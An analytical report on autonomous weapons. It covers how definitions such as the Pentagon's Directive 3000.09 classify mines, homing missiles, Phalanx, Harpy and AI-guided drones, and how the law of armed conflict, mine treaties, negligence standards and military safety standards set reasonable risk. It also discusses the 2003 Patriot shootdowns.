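# Reasonable risk and the delegation of attack decisions to autonomous weapons

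## Automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Militaries have long used weapons that complete an attack after a person starts it. Armies bury mines that explode under whoever steps on them. Navies fit ships with guns that can fire on incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each burst, and air forces use missiles that steer themselves to aircraft many miles away.

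Lawyers and ethicists mostly judge such weapons by the danger they pose to people it is illegal to attack, such as civilians, prisoners and soldiers who have surrendered. Under what this report calls the reasonable-risk standard, a force may use a weapon if the risk to those people is justified and the force has reduced it as far as is feasible. The dispute over autonomous weapons is largely about whether that standard is enough when machines make more of the choices. Some think it is. Others hold that delegation, which means letting a machine choose whom or what to attack when a person would otherwise choose, raises an issue that remains whatever the level of risk.

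### Five attacks, from activation to impact

An automatic weapon fires or detonates on a fixed, simple trigger condition. A pressure mine is a simple example. A soldier chooses where to place it, arms it and perhaps records its position, but has no further part in its operation. When something presses on the mine with more than a set weight, the fuse fires the charge. Because the mine detects only weight, a rifleman or a farmer can set it off, even years later. Treaties now limit the use of these mines.

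Far less is left undecided when a pilot launches an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz 2016) describes it as a "fire and forget" weapon. The pilot usually cannot see the other aircraft and decides to launch based on long-range radar data. The missile then flies towards the target by internal navigation and uses its own radar to find and destroy it. The pilot therefore chooses a particular aircraft, but the missile's electronics determine which radar echo to treat as that aircraft in the last part of the flight. If a second aircraft has strayed into the area that the missile's radar searches, the missile can hit that aircraft instead.

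Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a radar-directed gun that defends ships at short range. An operator normally identifies incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, as Horowitz explains, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer selects the targets and fires. The operator can stop it with an override switch. In automatic mode, the operator judges that the ship is under attack and lets the computer fire at anything it classes as a threat, but does not decide on each target individually.

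The Israeli Harpy uses the same arrangement for attack. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes its target. Its crew chooses where to send it and what type of radar it should look for. The Harpy searches until its sensor picks up a matching signal, then dives on the source. Nobody has chosen that particular radar, and the crew may not know where it is or whether it will switch on.

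A current drone with AI target recognition can fall at several points along this range. Its software compares the camera image with patterns learned from many example images and computes how well an object fits a category such as "tank" or "parked bomber". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes the quadcopters that Ukraine flew against airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The onboard software could adjust the flight path after the radio link failed, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Without the operator's selection, the same sort of drone would search for and attack anything that fits the category.

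The technical sophistication of these weapons is a poor guide to how much their users leave undecided. The mine is the crudest of the five and leaves the most to chance, because its user chooses the place but not the victim or the time. The AMRAAM contains far more computing, but its user makes a much more specific choice.

### The Pentagon's definitions, and the trouble with homing

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. They depend on the concept of target selection, which the directive defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, without requiring that the machine understand anything.

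The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and home in on the selected target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Human-supervised weapons ("operator-supervised" in the 2023 text) are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description. Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon without human supervision, because its crew selects a type of radar rather than a specific one. The directive does not cover mines.

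Homing munitions are hard to classify under this scheme. The directive classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded sky with no particular aircraft in mind, it would be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. Horowitz points out that if homing counts as selecting, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

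The term "specific target group" is also imprecise. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies under the directive, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's analysis gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the drones are still carrying out the commander's selection or making new selections.

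Broad definitions also include many older weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that the Pentagon's wording covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, whether or not the directive applies to them. Narrow definitions can exclude too much. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition to support that statement. Philosophers sometimes set an even stricter standard. Robert Sparrow, for example, ties autonomy to actions that express an agent's own ends. The functional definition is a more useful starting point because it leaves open whether a machine that selects a target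 has decided anything.

The American directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, but no updated text seems to be public, and Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 wording in a draft dated 3 November.

### What the law requires of an attack

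Who or what selects a target does not by itself determine whether the attack is lawful. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish news outlet Anews noted in its November 2026 account of the Geneva arms talks. It imposes three main duties here.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, such as waiting for a street to empty or choosing a smaller warhead.

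An attack by a Harpy can satisfy distinction and still be disproportionate. Horowitz remarks that the Harpy will destroy its target whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school. If the radar belongs to an enemy air-defence battery, it is a military objective, and in that respect the attack satisfies distinction. Proportionality depends on who is in the building and on how much the loss of the radar matters that day. The Harpy's sensor detects radar signals and measures neither, and recognising radars more accurately would not change that. Only the people who launch the Harpy can weigh these things, and they must do so beforehand, by limiting where and when it flies.

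### Munitions, platforms and planning systems

Horowitz argues that the ethical difficulty depends on what sort of system is autonomous, and he sorts the possibilities into three levels.

The lowest level is the munition. A person still launches it and judges, presumably with sufficient information, that firing is necessary. Horowitz sees no significant ethical difference at this level between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and "arguably even a bullet". The Harpy might do terrible damage to a school, but it runs no complicated algorithm that would make it inherently unpredictable. Existing ways of holding people accountable should work with modest changes.

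An autonomous platform is a ship or aircraft that selects targets and fires munitions at them. Horowitz found almost none in service in 2016, though the close-in guns were arguably an exception. He imagines a Reaper drone that, once activated, flies off to find and kill particular people. A platform confined to a small, clear war zone may be unobjectionable, but one that patrols in search of insurgents is much riskier because it has to do more to distinguish targets from everyone else. Responsibility is also harder to assign, since a commander who does not understand how the platform will carry out its mission may be unable to answer for it.

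The operational planning system is at the top, software that would take the place of commanders and their staffs. It might estimate the chance of winning, plan an operation and direct other weapons, human or robotic, to carry it out. Its plans could be logical according to its programming and still surprise the people carrying them out. Horowitz thinks there is a real and significant danger at this level of moral offloading, in which people stop feeling responsible for what they set in motion.

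The progression is persuasive as a rule of thumb, though the levels themselves seem to matter less than the features that usually come with them. Horowitz partly concedes this when he says that a cruise missile able to loiter for days and travel the world in search of named individuals would raise new questions, even though it is a munition. A Phalanx gun is a platform on his scheme, yet it is easier to justify than that missile. With each step from a bullet to a planning system, a person's original decision has to hold good for longer, over a larger area and in more varied situations. A cheap attack drone with a camera and a recognition program is built as a munition, but it may face the same problems of discrimination as a platform.

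His remark that no planning system appeared to exist, even in research, is also out of date, though systems that advise commanders still fall well short of replacing them. Just Security's analysis reports that the company Scale AI now promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and execute multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. It adds that AI has already automated or advised on parts of the targeting process in the war in Iran.

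### What is in use, and what people only claim

The best-documented cases are the older ones. Horowitz reported that the United States and more than two dozen other militaries field close-in weapon systems, many with an automatic mode. Harpy dates from the early 1990s. These weapons engage missiles, aircraft and radars.

Evidence about newer drones is thinner, and much of it comes from interested parties. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant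 to carry out precision strikes. The lack of a data link alone would not prove full autonomy, because the Spiderweb drones could also keep flying towards targets a person had picked after losing their signal.

A weapon's ability to operate autonomously is also weak evidence that it was used that way. Just Security's analysis cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission on their own. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. Whether a drone is used this way depends on settings and orders, which an observer of the strike cannot see. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

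The same July analysis found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but no direct official denial either. Its move toward autonomous warfare is clearer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that a new command for autonomous warfare was announced on 30 September 2026. The article also repeats an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but this figure includes remotely piloted drones, so it does not measure autonomy. In October, congressional auditors published a report that surveyed ten of more than 300 military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects' tasks included identifying battlefield targets automatically. Some were at an early stage, so the survey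 is evidence of what the Pentagon is building rather than what it has used.

On this evidence, weapons that autonomously engage missiles and radars are in established use, as are drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose. The use of weapons that themselves select people and vehicles as targets on the battlefield is plausible but contested.

### Risk, and who decides

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos accepts that AI might have flagged the contradictions in his information, but still thinks letting a machine make such a decision would be a mistake.

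Ramos's account contains two concerns. Most of his argument is about performance. He believes that in close combat among civilians, machines cannot judge what people can judge. This is a claim about how often people and machines would make mistakes, and evidence could in principle support or weaken it. It is part of the question of how much risk is acceptable, which the Pentagon's directive also addresses when it calls for unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels" and adds that this does not mean never engaging. But Ramos also remembers telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A lower error rate is no substitute for a person taking responsibility in this way. Whether the absence of such a person matters, and whether it matters at all who or what decides, is separate from the question of risk, and a weapon could do well on one and badly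 on the other. A minefield endangers anyone who crosses it, yet few people would say that the mine decided to kill them. A drone that identified enemy soldiers more reliably than any infantryman would lower the risk to civilians but would not answer the objection to delegating the decision.

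## How law and practice limit the risk from existing automatic weapons

Any weapon can kill the wrong person, so a rule that allowed no risk to civilians would forbid war altogether. The law of armed conflict instead expects attackers to behave reasonably. Courts and treaties have made it fairly clear what "reasonably" means. For mines, torpedoes and some artillery shells, states have turned part of that standard into time limits, failure rates and design rules.

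### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what he knew or should have known when he attacked. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, since he had honestly judged the danger from the conditions as they appeared to him.

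Later courts have required more than an honest belief. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Its test for a disproportionate attack was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who sincerely believes a building is empty fails this test if he ignored a report of families sheltering there.

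A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor accepted that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases. The test therefore allows a range of reasonable decisions, and a court can say with confidence only that some decisions fall outside it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and take all feasible care in choosing weapons and tactics. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Nobody can do this with a buried mine or a missile that takes no commands after launch, so users of such weapons have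 to take more care when deciding whether to lay or launch them.

The article does not define "feasible". *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on land mines and booby-traps known as Amended Protocol II, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. For mines, the circumstances include the minefield's effect on local people for as long as it lasts, possible fences and warning signs, the available alternatives and the military need for the minefield.

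The duty to take precautions is slightly lighter away from land. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare, notes that Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions in operations at sea or in the air, where the general rule requires "all feasible" ones. The Red Cross commentary on the article treats "all reasonable" as a little less demanding. The lighter rule covers a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water, but not an aircraft attacking a village, because the general rule also applies to air attacks on targets on land.

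Article 50 also requires attackers, when in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, to treat that person as one. The article sets no threshold for doubt, and states have interpreted it differently. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon denied in its law-of-war manual that any such presumption existed. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information indicates otherwise. A soldier applies the rule case by case, but for a weapon triggered by a sensor, someone has to set in advance how good a match must be before it fires, and no treaty specifies that threshold.

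### What negligence adds

Civil courts have a more explicit way to test whether someone took enough care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand compared three quantities. B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

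B < P × L.

Suppose a fence around a minefield would cost $20,000, and without it there is a 2% chance of an accident that a court would value at $4 million. The expected loss is $80,000, so it is negligent not to build the fence. A fence that only halved the chance of an accident would still reduce the expected loss by $40,000, which is more than it costs. The result can change if soldiers would have to build the fence under shellfire, because the burden then includes the danger to them.

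Hand's formula is a useful guide to reasonable care in war, but the law of armed conflict does not adopt it. The formula lets a person stop once the burden of further precautions exceeds the harm they are expected to prevent. An attacker who must do "everything feasible" may have to go further, since a precaution can be practicable even if its burden slightly exceeds its expected benefit. British safety law is closer to this standard. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Commanders also have no agreed rate for weighing their own soldiers' lives against those of civilians, so in war the quantities in Hand's comparison often have no common unit.

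Negligence in this sense is also rarely a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An officer's carelessness can therefore put a state in breach of its duty to take precautions without being a war crime.

### Mistaken attacks, side effects and intended harm

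Three attacks could each kill one farmer and still fall under different rules. A sniper might mistake the farmer's spade for a rifle, a pilot might bomb an ammunition depot knowing that the farmer is probably working beside it, or a militiaman might shoot the farmer to frighten the rest of the village.

Whether the sniper's shot is lawful depends on the checks he could have made and the doubt that remained. The pilot made no mistake about the target, so the lawfulness of the strike depends on whether the expected harm to the farmer was excessive relative to the value of destroying the depot. The reasonable-risk standard applies to both cases. It does not excuse the militiaman, however small the chance of a hit, because it never permits intended harm to civilians. Comparing weapons by expected civilian deaths therefore leaves out part of what the law prohibits.

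Mines make it hard to distinguish mistakes from side effects, because nobody identifies the victim when the mine explodes. Amended Protocol II therefore applies its rules to the placement of the mine. Placement is indiscriminate if it is not directed against a military objective, or if the person laying the mine may expect it to cause excessive incidental harm to civilians. When choosing where and when to lay a mine, a soldier has to make all the legal judgements that a rifleman could make just before firing.

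### Sea mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is an early attempt to require this sort of care in a weapon's design. Mines adrift from the Russo-Japanese War had killed fishermen and merchant seamen. The governments admitted in the preamble that they could not forbid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, so they limited how long a stray mine could remain dangerous.

Under the convention, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. For anchored mines still in place, the convention requires "every possible precaution" to protect peaceful shipping, notice of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit, and removal after the war. It also forbids laying mines off an enemy's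 coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. Because this rule depends on intention, a navy can easily evade it by naming a second purpose.

The convention had large gaps. States without mines of the required type only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the whole treaty applied only if every belligerent was a party. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on naval law, the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war and does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without contact. The article still concludes that the convention influenced the customary law of sea mines, which binds states whether or not they signed the treaty.

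### What the limits allow for 1,000 land mines

Amended Protocol II came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996* status record lists 106 parties. Its strictest technical rules cover remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which are scattered by artillery or aircraft and explode at the presence or touch of a person. Manufacturers must design them so that at least 90% of activated mines self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when an essential component, such as the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

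Suppose an aircraft scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them activate. All 1,000 may be dangerous during the first month, but at least 900 must have destroyed themselves by day 30. If the other 100 are still live, the back-up must disable at least 99 of them by day 120. If only ten mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable at least nine.

Exposure can also be measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine for one day. In the worst case that the limits allow, all 1,000 mines stay live for 30 days and 100 of them for another 90 days, for a total of 30,000 + 9,000 = 39,000 mine-days. Without such a mechanism, the same number of mines would produce 120,000 mine-days over the same period and then remain dangerous for years. The rule removes about two thirds of the exposure in the first four months and nearly all of it afterwards. More than three quarters of the remaining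 exposure falls in the first 30 days, when the fighting that justified the mines is most likely to be still under way.

These are design requirements, so they do not guarantee what will happen in a particular minefield, and confirming such a low failure rate by testing is difficult. A mine whose battery has run down still contains explosive and has to be cleared. The limits are also proportions, so they do not cap the total number of mines left live. If a million mines were scattered, 1,000 could still be live after 120 days without breaking the rule.

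Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand must either meet the same limits or put the mines inside a marked, fenced area monitored by military personnel, and clear the area before abandoning it. The protocol releases a force from the fencing and clearance duties if enemy action drives it out and makes compliance impossible. Civilians are also most likely to lose the protection of the guards at that point. The rule is looser for remotely delivered mines aimed at vehicles. They must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible", and no percentages apply.

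The difference may already have mattered in Iran. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes *Landmine Monitor 2026*, a yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, on visual evidence that US forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the air in or near populated areas there in March 2026. The evidence comes from open-source researchers, and the survey does not confirm the use.

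### The cluster-munition exception

A cluster munition opens in the air and releases smaller explosives called submunitions, many of which may fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans these weapons for its parties but leaves some sensor-fuzed munitions out of the definition. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets five conditions together:

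- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is the usual example. It releases two submunitions, which descend slowly while their sensors scan the ground for a vehicle. Each fires a metal slug at what it finds. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but the ban covers it because it carries forty such warheads.

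The article's stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as an advantage, because a submunition that looks for one object endangers a smaller area than one that explodes wherever it lands. But the text requires only that the submunition detect a "target object". The sensor does not have to distinguish a tank from a bus, or a tank in use from one whose crew has surrendered. The person who fires the shell still has to choose an area where nearly everything the sensor might detect is a lawful target.

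### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is harder to explain by risk alone. Its members agree never to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, so even a mine that met the limit of one in 1,000 and lay inside a guarded fence would be illegal for them to use.

In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) uses risk to explain why the Phalanx ship's gun has caused no outcry comparable to that over anti-personnel mines. A mine cannot tell friends, enemies and civilians apart, and many military leaders thought its tactical benefit was too small to justify the danger to civilians and their own troops. Phalanx is no better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, but it rarely needs to, because little other than an attacking missile approaches a warship low and fast over the sea. The United States kept its anti-personnel mines on similar reasoning, because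 it believed that self-destruction and limits on where troops could lay the mines reduced the danger enough.

Governments could have written that reasoning into the treaty during the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The United States made last-ditch proposals to amend it, including exceptions for mines in Korea and for self-destructing mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The Arms Control Association reported that the states in favour of a ban overwhelmingly rejected these proposals. African states, which made up about a third of the participants and included some of the countries worst affected by mines, insisted on an unambiguous and immediate ban, according to the Acronym Institute. The treaty therefore also banned mines that the negotiators knew posed less risk.

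The states that banned anti-personnel mines may still have been thinking about risk, but about the risk left by the rule as a whole rather than the risk from each mine. If the treaty had allowed one kind of anti-personnel mine, armies that stocked it could more easily have laid another, and inspectors would have had to check fuses and batteries. States had tried technical limits the year before, in a protocol that let governments delay compliance for up to nine years for some of their older mines. A complete ban is easier to follow, and even states that haven't joined it may be ashamed to break it. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history published by the Red Cross, notes that most states have observed the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets, although two major powers voted against it.

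Another explanation is that some governments refused to weigh these casualties against military advantage at all. In 2025, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recalled that leaders in Ottawa had vowed that "humanitarian norms must never yield to military objectives" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, Addressing States Parties to Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, Urges Stronger Resolve*). But he was rallying the treaty's members nearly three decades later, so his message is weak evidence of the negotiators' motives.

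There is less support for the idea that states objected to a fuse, instead of a person, setting off the explosion. The treaty's exclusion of mines that a soldier fires on command fits that idea, but the treaty also excludes anti-vehicle mines, which go off without a command. Pedestrians seldom set off anti-vehicle mines because these mines usually need a heavier load, although a bus or tractor can. A concern with civilian casualties explains both exclusions better. On balance, risk explains most of the ban, if we count the likely abuse of any exception as part of the risk.

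Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that the mine ban treaty has 162 parties and that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty's operation during its war with Russia, although the treaty does not permit suspension. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines. If its army scattered them all and they only just met the limits in Amended Protocol II, up to 15,000 would still work after 120 days. The treaty was meant to end the weighing of military benefit against risk, but the governments that left appear to have concluded that the Russian threat makes the mines' benefit worth the risk.

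The National reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84% of them civilians. This figure shows how serious the danger is, but not whether modern self-destructing mines are safe enough, because it includes casualties from old or improvised devices that never met any design standard.

### Legal review and the American safety standard

States usually adopt treaties on particular weapons after those weapons have caused harm. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is meant to catch problems earlier. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a military objective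 and whether they can limit its effects.

A review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. Reviewers can approve a radar-seeking missile for use against isolated air defences and attach a warning about using it near cities, but they cannot make a later commander follow the warning. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell how strict they were.

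Engineers use a different method. Under the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (issued in 2012 and amended in 2023), they rate each possible mishap by severity and probability, and the two ratings together give the level of risk. A mishap is "catastrophic" if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" mishaps include those that could cause permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that result in one or more lost working days, and "negligible" covers anything less. The probability levels run from "frequent" to "improbable". In the standard's sample scale, "remote" means a probability below one in 1,000 but at least one in a million over the life of an item.

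| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A high rating means that a more senior official has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, but it does not automatically stop the programme. Engineers must first try to remove the hazard by design, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then add warning devices, and only then rely on signs, procedures and training.

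Software does not fit the matrix well, because engineers cannot estimate the failure rate of a new program from past wear and breakage. The standard therefore replaces probability with five categories of control. Category 1 software controls hazardous hardware with no chance for a person or another mechanism to prevent a mishap. Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard or an operator to intervene. Category 3 software needs another control to complete its command, or has redundant protections. Category 4 software only gives an operator information that may influence a decision, and category 5 software has no effect on safety. The standard calls category 1 software "autonomous" whether or not it selects targets, so a program that times a detonation could belong there.

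Category and severity determine how much checking the software needs. If a category 1 program could cause a death, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and test it in depth for safety. They can skip analysing the detailed design and code for category 4 software that could also cause a death.

The standard covers only part of what the law means by reasonable risk, because it counts only unintended harm. It excludes the civilians whom a pilot expects to kill beside a depot with a bomb that works properly. It also requires an official to accept the remaining risk, but does not set how much is acceptable for a weapon that attacks by itself. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller address that question with their idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that an engineered system must reach.

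### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and can launch interceptors automatically or on an operator's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

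A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic identification signal, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The battery's communications gear was still in transit, so the crew had no data link to check what they were tracking. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had emphasised reacting quickly to generic threats over recognising false alarms.

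Horowitz observes that nobody was held personally accountable for what he calls a system malfunction. "Malfunction" only partly describes the Tornado case. The aircraft's identification equipment apparently failed, but the Patriot software applied its flawed criteria as written.

The crew may well have behaved reasonably, given that it believed a missile was coming at it, had a minute to act and could not reach anyone else. The people who prepared the battery for war are harder to defend. They could have narrowed the criteria to missiles that Iraq might have, or waited until the battery had its communications before relying on the criteria automatically. Neither step seems very burdensome compared with the possible loss of an aircraft and its crew. If so, the organisation failed to take reasonable care, even if no operator was at fault.

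The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, explained in 2005 why a low error rate had given so little protection. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 Patriot units were in the field, so the units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even one error per million observations would produce a few errors. The safety standard allows for this by describing a "remote" mishap as unlikely for one item but reasonably to be expected somewhere in a fleet.

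The board also criticised a largely automatic operating protocol and training that taught operators to trust the software. Operators with a minute to act, no second source of information and instructions to trust the display can add very little protection, even if they have the formal power to refuse to fire.

The victims were allied aircrew, whom the rules on civilians do not cover, so the shootdowns are evidence about reliability and care more than about distinction. If the same criteria had matched an airliner, the failure would have been a failure to verify the target under Article 57.

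### A missile that works as designed

On 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot mistakenly attacked a Patriot battery. His instruments had warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired an anti-radiation missile in response. The missile worked as designed and hit the battery's radar, but nobody died.

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, uses the same type of weapon to distinguish a missile's reliability from how well a crew uses it. The missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in the area its seeker covers, and it cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If a crew fires it where both are operating, it may well destroy an airport radar. Wood objects to calling such a missile unreliable, since it follows its rule predictably and the crew was negligent in using it where that rule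 gives the wrong result.

He concludes more generally that nobody can state how reliable a weapon is without specifying the task, the place and the user. Even a rifle's tendency to jam depends on whether it is used in a forest or a sandy desert and whether the soldier keeps sand out of the breech. A single laboratory score would mislead a commander in either place.

The conclusion is sound for the missile, because its rule is simple and a trained crew can predict what it will probably hit. Firing it at an isolated air-defence site may be entirely reasonable, but it breaches the duty to verify the target if the crew fires towards a city without checking for civilian radars. A court could find that breach without finding any defect in the missile.

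If every predictable error counts as the user's fault, designers can escape blame too easily. The American safety standard ranks training and procedures below changes to the weapon itself for good reason, since tired and frightened crews will sometimes ignore a warning. The United States later fitted some of its radar-seeking missiles with satellite navigation, which lets crews mark zones that the missile must avoid. Once a force has such missiles available, the law requires a commander who sends the older type into an area with civilian radars to explain why the safer one was not a feasible choice.

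## The argument that a low enough risk makes autonomous attack permissible

The states that agreed on failure rates for mines accepted that a few mines would still kill civilians, but they did not explain why this was compatible with those civilians' rights. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) address this question for autonomous weapons, arguing that the risk of mistakes does not rule out a weapon if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force and the risk is as low as technology allows. An army could then use the weapon knowing that it would sometimes kill the wrong person.

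Earlier defenders of autonomous weapons had mostly pointed to the number of lives the weapons might save. Simpson and Müller want an argument that works within just war theory, where saving more lives overall does not justify wronging an individual. Sparrow starts from the same assumption when he objects that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the machine's unjust killings. Simpson and Müller reply that whoever arms the machine and sends it out remains responsible, and they think the harder question is whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it.

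### A bridge and a malaria drug

No bridge can survive everything, so someone has to decide what it must withstand. In Simpson and Müller's example, the bridge must last 100 years in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, survive earthquakes up to magnitude 5 and carry vehicles of up to five tons. These requirements are the bridge's tolerance level. Whoever sets it must weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the bridge's value and the harm a collapse would do. They must also consider who would be harmed, because the people at risk are not always the people who benefit. The tolerance level is therefore a judgement about how reliable the bridge ought to be, which no measurement of its strength can settle.

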